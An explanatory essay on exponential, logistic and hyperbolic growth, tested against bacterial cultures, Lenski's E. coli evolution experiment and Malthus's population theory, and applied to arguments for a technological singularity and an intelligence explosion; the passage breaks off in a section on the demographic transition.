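# Exponential growth in biology, learning curves and investment, and what it implies for a technological singularity

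## What are exponential growth and a singularity?

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. Bacteria in fresh broth grow this way for some hours, and so does money in an account with a fixed interest rate. A technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technology advances too fast for people to foresee or control. Many writers have argued from exponential growth to a singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil called exponential growth "a feature of any evolutionary process, of which technology is a primary example", and expected it to lead to a singularity before the middle of this century.

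In ordinary speech, people say "exponential" when they mean "fast", but an account that pays 1% interest a year also grows exponentially. "Singularity" has at least three meanings, and an argument for one can easily be mistaken for an argument for another.

### Growth by a constant percentage

Write A for the size of whatever is growing, such as a number of cells or a bank balance, and dA/dt for the rate at which A changes at a given moment. In exponential growth this rate is proportional to A itself:

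dA/dt = kA

The constant k is the growth rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026), a paper on AI systems that build their own successors, gives the example of an animal population, where k is the birth rate minus the death rate. A population twice as large has twice as many births and deaths in a year, so it adds twice as many animals and grows by the same percentage.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by A. The left side is then (dA/dt)/A, which is the rate of change of the natural logarithm of A. So ln A climbs by the same amount k every year, and ln A = ln A₀ + kt, where A₀ is the size at the start. Undoing the logarithm gives

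A = A₀e^(kt)

where e is the constant 2.718…

The doubling time is the value of t at which e^(kt) equals 2, which is ln 2 divided by k, or about 0.693/k. Dividing 70 by the growth rate in percent gives approximately the same result, a shortcut called the "rule of 70". An account earning 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, an economy growing 3% a year in about 23, and anything growing 7% a year in about 10. The doubling time doesn't depend on the starting size, so at the same growth rate ten cells take as long to become twenty as ten million take to become twenty million. Ron Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, warns against using the rule for growth that isn't exponential, because its doubling time changes.

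Constant doubling does odd things to intuition. Kurzweil tells of a lake owner who sees lily pads on less than 1% of his lake and leaves for a few weeks' holiday. The pads double every few days. Seven doublings multiply them 128-fold, and he comes back to a covered lake and dead fish. (The story stops at a convenient moment. One more doubling would need a second lake.)

The logarithm in the derivation also explains why people plot such growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances up the axis stand for equal multiples, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Since ln A rises by k every year, the exponential becomes a straight line with slope k, which has no point where growth takes off. On an ordinary scale, the same numbers look flat for a long time, then bend and rise steeply. Kurzweil calls the bend the "knee of the curve", and in 2005 he placed information technology at the start of it.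 But the bend appears only because of the ordinary scale, and its position depends on where the chart ends. On any ordinary chart of a long run of 7% annual growth, the last ten years fill the upper half, whether the chart ends in 1900 or in 2100. If the chart is extended by ten years and rescaled to fit, the stretch that looked steep moves into the lower half.

### A ceiling, or a rising growth rate

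Nothing in dA/dt = kA can ever stop the growth. The usual repair is to subtract a second term, for an effect such as overcrowding, which is negligible at first and comes to dominate later:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

This is the logistic equation, and its solution is an S-curve. K is the ceiling on A. When A is a population, biologists call K the carrying capacity, the largest number that the environment can sustain. When A is 1% of K, the percentage growth rate is 99% of its full value. At half of K, the percentage rate has fallen by half, but the curve is steepest there because A is much larger. Close to K, growth nearly stops.

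The equation can also depart from the exponential in another way, through the returns on size. Economists usually write

dA/dt = kA^r

and call r a measure of returns. Doubling A multiplies dA/dt by 2^r. At r = 1 this is the old exponential. At r = 0 the size of A makes no difference to its growth, which is a straight line, and at r = ½ growth follows the square of time, faster than a line and slower than any exponential. Values of r below 1 mean diminishing returns: the process still feeds itself, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

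Above 1 the percentage growth rate itself goes up as A goes up. Take r = 2, where the percentage rate is proportional to A. Nielsen shows that the simplest way to see what happens is to plot 1/A, because it falls in a straight line:

1/A = 1/A₀ − kt

Because 1/A falls in a straight line, it reaches zero at a definite time, t = 1/(kA₀), when A becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, and that time is a finite-time singularity. Nielsen also points out that the straight line has no kink, so hyperbolic growth, like exponential growth, has no identifiable date at which it takes off.

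Numbers make the difference plainer. Start each quantity at 1, with k at 7% a year, and give the logistic a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential (r = 1) | Hyperbolic (r = 2) | Logistic (ceiling 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 14 | 2.7 | 50 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 4.1 | none | 3.9 |
| 50 | 33 | none | 25 |
| 100 | 1,097 | none | 92 |

The exponential keeps doubling every 9.9 years. The hyperbola first doubles after 7.1 years, then after another 3.6, 1.8 and 0.9, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 14.3 years, and past that date the formula has no meaningful value. In the first five years, all three curves look much the same. The logistic stays within about 3% of the exponential for twenty years, so slightly noisy data from those years would not show whether a ceiling existed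 or where it was.

Raising r even slightly above 1 turns exponential growth into hyperbolic growth. If r is 1.1 instead of 2, the first doubling takes 9.6 years, which few data sets could distinguish from the exponential's 9.9, yet A still reaches infinity after about 143 years. Economists therefore call r = 1 a "knife-edge". Ord cautions that the knife-edge is partly a result of choosing to model growth with a power of A. If dA/dt instead equals A times the logarithm of A, the growth outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. So growth can be super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising, without having a finite-time singularity.

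### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, "singularity" can describe a property of a formula, such as the hyperbola becoming infinite at year 14.3. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He treats the date as physicists often treat singularities in their own models, as a sign that something the model leaves out must change the growth before then. In the example above, A would have to go from 50 to 2,500 in a little over three months just before the singularity, and some input would presumably have run short long before that. The model could still be useful, because a hyperbola might describe growth through many orders of magnitude better than an exponential does and fail only near the singularity.

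In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten argued that a literal singularity needs growth faster than any exponential, and that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows so fast. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that human population and output had grown faster than exponentially over the long run, with population growth rising from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and eventually 1%. If these figures are even roughly right, Felten's claim is too strong. Christiano agreed with him that growth rates could not keep rising indefinitely, but thought the main question was whether there was still room for growth of 10% or 100% a year, which most people would call a singularity even if growth never became infinite.

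The second meaning is the intelligence explosion, an idea from the British mathematician I. J. Good. An early form appears in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). In it, people build a machine as intelligent as a gifted human, educate it, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, and defined "explosive" in an endnote as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed that the date would be 1978.

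Good gave the idea its standard form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Ord quotes his definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Ord notes that the argument relies on repetition, in which the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on.

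Good's definition describes a feedback loop but gives no equation and no value for r, so it leaves open whether successive improvements get larger or smaller and whether they come faster or slower. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress can slow down or level off like the logistic curve, even though every machine is better than the one that built it. Good's premises therefore don't justify the word "unquestionably".

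In the third meaning, a singularity is the point beyond which people can no longer predict the future. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), describes it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge traced the word to John von Neumann, who according to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam had spoken in the 1950s of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. His own singularity depends on greater-than-human intelligence, which would drive progress and create still more intelligent successors "on a still-shorter time scale". In his account, Good's loop is what causes human prediction to fail. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

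Kurzweil defines the Singularity more broadly, as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". He says growth rates will "still be finite", but so high that the curve will look vertical.

The writer Kevin Kelly objected to that last phrase in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay in The Technium. On a steady exponential, Kelly wrote, the part of the curve that looks like a vertical wall moves along with the observer. Someone who drew the chart a century earlier would see the same wall at the right-hand edge, and so would someone who drew it a thousand years from now. Kelly is right mathematically. In A = A₀e^(kt), every finite date gives a finite size and a finite slope, the percentage growth rate is always the same, and moving s years along the curve only multiplies the size and slope by e^(ks). A steady exponential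 therefore has no singular date.

Kurzweil's *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) concedes that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but maintains that its later stages have larger consequences. It compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot easily see, rather than to a point of infinity. Its example of growing consequences is the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When the network grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in a few years, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. When it later grew from 10 million to 80 million, the curve looked identical, but the effects were far larger.

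This reply is fair, but it changes what a growth curve can prove. A smooth exponential can cross an important level, such as the number of users at which a network becomes worth joining, and that crossing has a real date. But the level depends on facts about networks and people, and can't be found from the curve alone. Whether people can foresee what is coming also depends on more than the curve. With growth of 7% a year, someone who can cope with only a fixed amount of novelty falls behind, while someone whose knowledge and tools also grow by 7% a year keeps up indefinitely. An exponential trend in technology therefore doesn't support a singularity in the first sense. It is irrelevant to the second unless AI systems are themselves doing the research, and it supports the third only with an extra premise about what people can absorb.

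Dividing cells multiply exponentially, and populations do so while food and space last. The cost of many products falls by a steady percentage as manufacturers gain experience, and invested capital compounds. The argument tested here is that technology, which shows similar curves, will also keep growing exponentially, or faster, until it reaches a singularity. The similarity is weak evidence for this, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same curve for a while, and the table above shows how long growth can continue before its limit becomes visible. Each case raises three questions. The first is what feeds back on what. A cell produces another cell that can divide, whereas a cheaper solar panel does not design the next one. The second is how long each cycle of feedback takes and whether that time can shrink. The third is what runs out first, whether food, space, customers, money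 or ideas that are still easy to find.

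## Why do dividing cells multiply exponentially, and what stops them?

A bacterium reproduces by growing to about twice its size and splitting in two. Both halves are complete bacteria that can do the same again. Most products can't make more of themselves. Loaves of bread don't add to a bakery's capacity, so a bakery that makes a thousand loaves today makes a thousand tomorrow.

A bacterial culture that starts with x cells has 2x after every cell has divided once, and 2ⁿx after n rounds of division (Monod, 1949, *The Growth of Bacterial Cultures*). If the rounds come at a steady pace, n rises in proportion to time and the growth is exponential. The cells don't have to divide at the same time, since staggered divisions only make the curve smooth instead of stepped. Nearly all of them must be able to divide, though, and Monod thought this a fairly good assumption for a uniform culture.

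While food is plentiful, a cell divides at the same rate however many neighbours it has. The culture's percentage growth rate therefore stays constant as it gets bigger, which means r = 1 in the equation dA/dt = kA^r. For hyperbolic growth, cells would have to divide faster in larger cultures.

### From fresh broth to a full flask

When someone moves a few cells from an old culture into fresh broth, the population hardly grows at first. During this lag phase, according to teaching notes from the Community College of Baltimore County, the cells adapt to the broth and make the molecules they need for rapid growth. Growth then speeds up until it reaches a constant percentage rate, and the exponential phase begins. Monod recommended plotting growth on a base-2 logarithmic scale, where each unit is one doubling. Eventually the growth rate falls to zero in the stationary phase, and it may turn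 negative as cells die.

The bacteria end their own exponential growth by changing the broth they live in. Monod listed the usual causes: a nutrient runs out, toxic waste builds up, or the balance of ions changes, especially the acidity.

The slowdown can be much more abrupt than on a logistic curve. Monod noted that the slowing phase of a real culture is often too short to notice. A culture that lives on a single sugar can grow at nearly its full rate until the sugar is almost gone, so someone who watched only the growth rate would get almost no warning. If the culture doubles every 20 minutes, about three-quarters of the sugar is left 40 minutes before it runs out, and about half is left 20 minutes before.

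More food doesn't prolong exponential growth by much. Monod found that the total growth of a culture is usually proportional to the amount of the limiting nutrient. In one set of measurements that he reprinted, purple bacteria grew to 0.18 milligrams per millilitre on 0.5 milligrams of acetate, and to 1.12 milligrams on 3 milligrams of acetate, so six times the food gave about six times the bacteria. Twice the food therefore allows one more doubling, and a thousand times the food allows about ten. For bacteria that double every 20 minutes, ten doublings take three hours and 20 minutes.

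A standard classroom calculation imagines that the food never runs out. In the version by Gottschalk (2012), in *Extremely small but incredibly active*, a single cell of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, weighs 10⁻¹² grams (one picogram) and divides every 20 minutes. The Earth weighs 6 × 10²⁷ grams, or 6 × 10³⁹ times as much as the cell. The number of doublings needed to match it is the logarithm of that ratio divided by the logarithm of 2:

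39.78 / 0.301 ≈ 132

At three doublings an hour, the colony would weigh about a gram after 13 hours, about a ton after 20, and as much as the Earth after 44. Gottschalk lets the cells divide for 48 hours and gets nearly 1,000 Earths, though a more precise figure is about 3,700. He adds that real cells would run short of nutrients within a few hours. To keep doubling, the bacteria would need a food supply that also doubled every 20 minutes, and cell division doesn't provide one.

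### Why bacteria don't divide even faster

Growth ends when food runs out. When *E. coli* has everything it needs, it doubles in 20 minutes, partly because it is so small. Gottschalk points out that cutting a one-centimetre cube into cubes as small as bacteria gives the same volume 10,000 times as much surface. A small cell can therefore take in nutrients and get rid of waste very quickly for its volume.

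The cell must also rebuild its own machinery. Ribosomes are the large molecular complexes that make all of a cell's proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*, a 2024 essay by the journalist Kamal Nahas, gives rough estimates from researchers at the California Institute of Technology. A ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids, the links in a protein chain, and adds about 15 a second to the protein it is making. One ribosome therefore needs about eight minutes to make the proteins for another. It would need more than two years to make all the protein in a cell, about a billion amino acids. To make that much protein in 20 minutes, the cell needs about 55,000 ribosomes, and it has between 10,000 and 100,000.

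These figures lead to a limit on growth. Write R for the number of ribosomes, T for the eight minutes, and φ for the fraction of ribosomes that are busy making ribosomal proteins. Then

dR/dt = (φ/T)R

This is exponential growth at the rate φ/T. If every ribosome made only ribosomes, φ would be 1 and their number would double in 0.69T, or a little under six minutes. The doubling time is less than eight minutes because many ribosomes share the work on each new one, which can then start working sooner. But ribosomes must also make the enzymes that the cell needs to digest food, copy DNA and build its wall, which lowers φ. On these numbers, a cell that doubles in 20 minutes has about 29% of its ribosomes making ribosomes, and a cell that doubles in an hour has about 10%.

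In steady growth, every kind of protein keeps the same share of the total, so φ is also roughly the share of the cell's protein that is in ribosomes. The equation therefore implies that this share rises linearly with the growth rate. Scott and colleagues found this pattern in 2010 when they grew *E. coli* on better and worse nutrients. *Gene expression in growing cells* (2023), which derives this relationship in much the same way, cites similar results for budding yeast.

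A straight line alone could have other causes, so experiments that interfere with the ribosomes are a harder test. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017) reviews several. In mutants with slow ribosomes, the line is still straight but steeper, as expected if T is larger. When researchers slowed the ribosomes with an antibiotic and kept the nutrients constant, growth fell and the ribosomal share rose. Under some conditions the line bends, largely because the ribosomes work more slowly.

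Copying DNA also takes time, but bacteria can start new rounds of copying before the old ones finish. This lets *E. coli* divide every 20 minutes even though it needs 40 to copy its genome. Overlapping doesn't get around the limit on ribosomes, because the cell has only a limited number to build proteins with. Asimov Press reports doubling times of 9.4 minutes for the salt-marsh bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* and about six minutes for *Clostridium perfringens*, which causes gut infections. Based on the *E. coli* figures, six minutes would leave almost no time to make anything except ribosomes, so either *C. perfringens* has faster ribosomes or the estimates are too rough to use at that precision. The tuberculosis bacterium is much slower, taking 24 hours to double.

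A billion cells have more ribosomes than one cell, but each ribosome works at the same speed. The feedback therefore multiplies cells without shortening the doubling time.

### Tumours slow down early

Asimov Press notes that HeLa cells, a line of human cancer cells common in laboratories, double every 17 hours in culture and can do so indefinitely. At that rate, a tumour of one gram would weigh a kilogram in a week. Solid tumours in the body don't keep this up, because their percentage growth rate typically falls as they get larger. Researchers often describe the fall with the Gompertz curve, which takes its name from the nineteenth-century actuary Benjamin Gompertz:

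dA/dt = kA ln(K/A)

A is the size of the tumour and K is its ceiling. Each tenfold increase in size lowers the percentage growth rate by the same amount. The logarithm, ln(K/A), is 4.6 when the tumour is at 1% of its ceiling and 2.3 at 10%, so the growth rate halves between those sizes. Over the same range, the growth rate of a logistic curve falls by only about 9%.

Cells deep inside a tumour often lie far from a blood vessel and run short of oxygen and food, so many of them stop dividing or die. The share of cells still dividing falls as the tumour grows. The Gompertz curve is mainly a convenient fit for this slowdown, and other slowing curves can often match the same measurements about as well. The slowdown seems to come largely from the cells' surroundings, since HeLa cells, which are also cancer cells, keep doubling at a steady rate when they have fresh medium and enough room.

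### The long-term evolution experiment

So far we have treated every new cell as a copy of the old one. But copying is slightly inaccurate, so over many generations natural selection can improve the cell's design as well as increase its numbers. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment that measures this improvement, which lets us compare multiplication and improvement in the same organism.

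In *Introduction to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE)*, Lenski describes twelve populations of *E. coli*, all from one ancestral strain and kept in separate flasks. Every day someone moves 1% of each population into fresh medium, where glucose is the limiting nutrient. The bacteria grow 100-fold in a few hours, use up the glucose, and stop growing until the next day. Growing 100-fold takes about 6⅔ doublings, so the populations go through about 6⅔ generations a day. Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the laboratory freezes samples, which it can later thaw and grow alongside their descendants.

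According to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025), Lenski oversaw the first 75,000 generations. In 2022 the experiment moved to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, which took it to 82,000. It resumed at Michigan State on 10 September 2025 and has since passed 82,500, according to LTEE's *Return of the coli*. The growth has lasted this long only because researchers throw away 99% of the bacteria every day. If they didn't, and one cell's descendants doubled 82,000 times, the number of cells would have nearly 25,000 digits.

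To measure improvement, the researchers mix evolved bacteria with a reference strain in one flask. One strain forms red colonies and the other white, so the researchers can count each at the start and at the end. Fitness is the number of times the evolved strain doubles divided by the number of times the reference strain doubles. A fitness of 1.7 means that the evolved strain doubles 17 times while the reference strain doubles ten times.

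It doesn't mean that the evolved bacteria would grow 70% faster alone. *The stagnation paradox* found this misreading on Wikipedia in 2021, supported by a citation to a paper that reported that the evolved populations yielded fewer cells than the ancestor when each grew separately. The evolved cells are larger, and part of their advantage is a quick start. According to Michigan State University, the ancestor took about an hour to begin growing in fresh medium, whereas its descendants begin almost at once. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) shows that which of two mutants ranks higher can also depend on whether fitness is measured per generation, as in this experiment, or per daily cycle.

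Lenski had expected fitness to reach a ceiling in such a simple and constant environment. In *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations* (2013), Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two formulas for the first 50,000 generations. One of them levels off. (Biologists call it "hyperbolic", but it has nothing to do with hyperbolic growth.) The other is a power law, in which fitness rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit. With t as the number of generations and w as fitness relative to the ancestor, the best fit was

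w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

| Generation | Fitness, power law | Fitness, levelling-off curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| 10,000 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| 20,000 | 1.55 | 1.57 |
| 40,000 | 1.66 | 1.63 |
| 60,000 | 1.72 | 1.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.25 | 1.70 |

The two curves stay close for 40,000 generations, but the power law fits the data much better. When fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted the later data well, whereas the levelling-off curve was repeatedly too low.

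*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) reports a new test at 60,000 generations, based on more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the twelve populations. The opponent was a bacterium from generation 40,000, because small differences are easier to measure between strains of similar fitness. All nine populations had improved since generation 40,000, by 5.1% on average. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the levelling-off curve 1.3%. The power law was much closer, but its prediction was too low by a margin that was just statistically significant. The gains also showed no clear decline between the first 10,000 of these generations and the second, although a small decline would be hard to detect with nine populations. If the power law is wrong, these data suggest that fitness gains slow down less than it implies.

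### Copies and designs

With enough food, the number of cells doubles every generation. Fitness, if the power law holds, takes about 286,000 generations to reach twice the ancestor's level, which is 118 years at the experiment's pace. The next doubling takes about 174,000 years. The fitted curve also satisfies the equation dw/dt = kw^r from the previous section, with r at about −9.5, so each gain in fitness makes further gains much slower.

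Most of the easy improvements came early. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes large, step-like gains in roughly the first 2,000 generations. In the model by Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski, two effects are enough to produce a power law. One is that a helpful mutation tends to add less to a bacterium that is already fit. *Epistasis* discusses a likely reason, based on simulations of *E. coli* metabolism. Enzymes work in sequence, so if mutations keep speeding up one of them, a later one soon limits the overall rate, and speeding up the first any more gains nothing. The other effect is competition between helpful mutations. These bacteria don't mate, so two helpful mutations that arise in different cells can't combine, and the descendants of one cell tend to crowd out those of the other.

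The experiment's medium contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat under these conditions. After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one of the twelve flasks, and so far no other, evolved the ability to eat it. The extra food made the flask visibly cloudier. Lenski and colleagues excluded this population from the smooth curve because the usual competitions no longer measured its fitness properly. The power law therefore describes steady refinement, and it can't be used to forecast how often bacteria will evolve the ability to eat a new food.

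The slowing and the rare jump don't establish how fast deliberate design can improve. Evolution has to "retrofit" existing genes, as Asimov Press puts it, and each step must survive competition with everything else in the flask. But an engineer can start from scratch, combine good ideas from different places, or accept a worse version for a while to reach a better one.

The experiment also prevents one kind of feedback. The daily transfer limits the bacteria to 100-fold growth, or 6⅔ generations a day, however fit they become. Fitter bacteria use up the glucose sooner, then stop growing until the next transfer. One improvement therefore can't make the next arrive sooner, and r might be very different in a process where it could.

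A higher mutation rate is the nearest thing to an exception. Three of the nine populations that Lenski and colleagues tested had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than normal, which gives selection more variants to act on. Those three were fitter than the other six at every point tested. But the typical spread in fitness among all nine populations was only about 5%, so the higher mutation rate made a fairly small difference. Most random mutations are useless or harmful, and an engineer who could predict which changes were worth trying might gain much more from the same number of attempts.

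Designers do face the next bottleneck, because any process whose steps depend on one another has one. Their results with cell division have been modest. Asimov Press reports that biologists at Yonsei University in South Korea gave a slow strain of *E. coli* two extra starting points for copying its DNA, which cut its doubling time from an hour to 56 minutes. Another team removed seemingly unnecessary genes from a small bacterium, and it divided more slowly the more genes it lost. But natural selection has acted on the speed of bacteria for some 3.5 billion years, and a product developed for only a few decades may have far more room for improvement.

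## Was Malthus right about population growth?

Bacteria in a flask multiply until the sugar is gone. In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* that food limits human populations too. People can produce more food, but he thought they could not do so as fast as their numbers could grow. He was answering William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who expected reason to bring society ever closer to perfection. Malthus thought the pressure of population on food would always prevent this.

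### Malthus's two series

The *Essay* starts from the assumptions that people need food and that "the passion between the sexes" will stay about as strong as it is. Malthus then claims that unchecked population grows in a "geometrical ratio" and food only in an "arithmetical ratio". A geometrical series is exponential growth counted in steps, since it multiplies by the same number at every step, while an arithmetical series grows in a straight line because it adds the same amount each time.

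His evidence for the first claim came from the United States, where land was plentiful and people married young. The population there had doubled in 25 years, or grown about 2.8% a year. Census figures support this. The population rose from 3.9 million in 1790 to 31.4 million in 1860, which is three doublings in 70 years, although immigration supplied part of the increase.

Malthus based his claim about food only on a judgement about farmland. He thought Britain might double its harvest in 25 years with the best possible policy, but that nobody who knew the land could expect it to double again in the next 25. He therefore allowed for the same absolute increase every 25 years, which he considered generous. Wheat and cattle multiply too, and wheat does so far faster than people, so land is the scarce resource in his argument.

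He worked out the series for Britain, assuming that it had seven million inhabitants and just enough food for them:

| Years from the start | Unchecked population (millions) | Food for (millions) | People without food (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 | 77 |

Malthus meant that something must hold Britain's population down to the food supply long before 77 million people were starving. He described two kinds of check. The preventive check lowers births, because people who foresee that they can't support a family marry late or not at all. The positive check raises deaths, through hunger, disease and the neglect of children in poor families. In 1798 he thought that both came down to misery or vice. His second edition, in 1803, added "moral restraint", meaning chastity until a late marriage, which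 made the outlook slightly less grim.

Malthus also applied his series to the whole world, starting from one billion people. After 225 years, unchecked population would be 512 billion, with food for ten billion. Those 225 years ended in 2023. *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024), a United Nations press release carried by Scoop, gives a world population of 8.2 billion in 2024. His guess for food therefore came surprisingly close, but growth was far from the equal steps he assumed. World population rose by about 0.6 billion in the nineteenth century, whereas since 1961 it has risen by about two billion every 25 years, and cereal harvests have grown even faster.

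### Why better technology meant more people

Malthus described a cycle in which extra people push wages down and food prices up, hardship discourages marriage, and cheap labour encourages farmers to cultivate more land until families can live comfortably again. Economists have since made this into a model of income. Write P for population, B for the level of technology and y for income per head. With a fixed amount of land,

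y = B/P^a

where a measures how much crowding hurts. If a is ½, doubling the population on the same land lowers income per head by 29%.

In the second part of the model, births and deaths depend on income. At some income y\*, births equal deaths and population stays constant. Above it, people marry earlier and fewer children die, so population grows. Below it, population shrinks.

Suppose a better plough raises B by 10%. Income per head also rises by 10% at first, and births begin to exceed deaths. The extra people have to share the same land, so income falls, and population keeps growing until income is back at y\*. Setting y equal to y\* gives the final population:

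P = (B/y\*)^(1/a)

With a at ½, P depends on the square of B, so the plough ends up supporting 21% more people, who are no richer than people were before it. This adjustment can take a long time. If an income 10% above y\* makes population grow by 0.1% a year, and growth slows in proportion to the remaining gain, half of the gain remains after about 130 years.

If technology keeps improving, income settles a little above y\*, at the level where population growth cancels the effect of the progress. If a is still ½, progress of 0.05% a year would make population grow by 0.1% a year and hold income about 10% above y\*. Living standards would stay flat even though technology grew exponentially.

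The model also allows income to keep rising without any change in how people behave. Population can't grow much faster than the 2.8% a year that Malthus found in America. If a is ½, growth at that rate lowers income by about 1.4% a year, so technology that improved by 2% a year would make people steadily richer however many children they had. Malthus assumed that farming could never improve at a constant percentage rate for long, and his pessimism depends on that assumption as much as on the birth rate.

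### The evidence from before industry

Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor tested the model across countries in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011), using estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Places with better land or an earlier start in farming had denser populations but not noticeably higher incomes, as the model implies. The weak point is the data. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane questions such population estimates in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years* (2023), and incomes in the year 1 are even harder to estimate.

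England has better records, and the Black Death provides a natural experiment. It killed between a third and a half of the population in 1348 and 1349, and later outbreaks kept numbers low for more than a century. Labourers' real wages roughly doubled by the middle of the fifteenth century, then lost much of that gain as the population recovered in the sixteenth. This is good evidence that a larger population lowered wages, but much weaker evidence that high wages raised population, since numbers stayed low for generations while wages were high. Recurring plague may explain that.

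Stephen Broadberry and colleagues found a less Malthusian pattern in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015). They estimated that output per head rose after the plague, kept most of its gains when population recovered, and by 1700 was about twice its 1270 level. Wages and output per head can diverge if people work more days in the year, so these estimates don't flatly contradict the wage evidence. But a doubling over four centuries is hard to reconcile with a model in which income always returns to the same level.

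In *Was Malthus Right?* (2007), a statistical study of England, Esteban Nicolini found that low wages stopped raising deaths during the seventeenth century and that high wages stopped raising births before 1740. If he is right, both checks on population had largely stopped working in England before Malthus was born in 1766. Malthus's model seems to describe a slow tendency in much of the pre-industrial world fairly well, but as a strict law it had already failed in England by his time.

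### The ceiling that moved

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst took Malthus's geometrical growth as his starting point in 1838 and added a brake. He subtracted a term that grows with the square of the population:

dP/dt = mP − nP²

This is the logistic equation, with the ceiling K equal to m divided by n. The brake can represent poor soil, crowding or anything else, as long as its strength depends only on the number of people. Verhulst had very few censuses to work with. In 1845 he estimated Belgium's ceiling at about 6.6 million people. Two years later, using a different formula for the brake, he raised the estimate to 9.4 million. Belgium now has nearly 12 million people.

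In 1920 the American biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed rediscovered Verhulst's logistic curve without knowing of his work, and fitted it to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in a straight line as population rises. In their fit, it falls from 3.1% a year for an almost empty country to about 1.7% at the 1910 population of 92 million. If the line continues, growth reaches zero at 197 million. Pearl and Reed extrapolated this ceiling from the slowdown and had no separate measurement of how many people American land could feed.

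| Year | Pearl and Reed's curve (millions) | Census (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 122 | 123 |
| 1950 | 149 | 151 |
| 1960 | 159 | 179 |
| 1970 | 168 | 203 |
| 2000 | 185 | 281 |
| 2020 | 190 | 331 |

The forecast looked very accurate for 40 years. Then high birth rates after the Second World War, and later renewed immigration, pushed the population above the supposed maximum in the 1960s. The curve's figure for 2020 is too low by a factor of 1.7. Extending the 21% growth of the decade before 1910 would have given a forecast of about 750 million for 2020, which is too high by a factor of 2.3. Over a century, the S-curve was only slightly more accurate than the simple exponential.

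Pearl could explain such failures. In the 1920s he argued that a change in a country's economy can start a new cycle of growth with a higher ceiling, as he thought industry had done in Germany. His argument is plausible, but it makes the curve nearly useless for long forecasts, because any growth past the ceiling can be counted as a new cycle. A flask holds a fixed amount of sugar, but the amount of food a country can obtain depends on its crop yields, fertiliser and trade, all of which people can change.

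The Earth as a whole cannot import anything, but the number of people it can support still depends on what they do. In wallstreet-online's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, a German news agency report, the demographer Frank Swiaczny gives more weight to how people produce and consume than to how many of them there are. The report gives the expert view that the planet could feed 10.3 billion people under optimal conditions, but not under present ones.

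### Richer people had fewer children

World population growth had been speeding up for centuries, but it peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%. Food per head was rising and death rates were falling, so Malthus's positive check didn't cause the slowdown. People were having fewer children, and in general they were getting richer.

Demographers call this change the demographic transition. The population grows rapidly during it because deaths fall before births do. At first both are high, with perhaps 40 births and 38 deaths a year for every thousand people, so the population grows by 0.2% a year. Better food, clean water and medicine then cut deaths to, say, 15 while births stay at 40, and growth rises to 2.5%, enough to double the population in 28 years. A generation or more later, births fall too, perhaps to 15, and growth stops.

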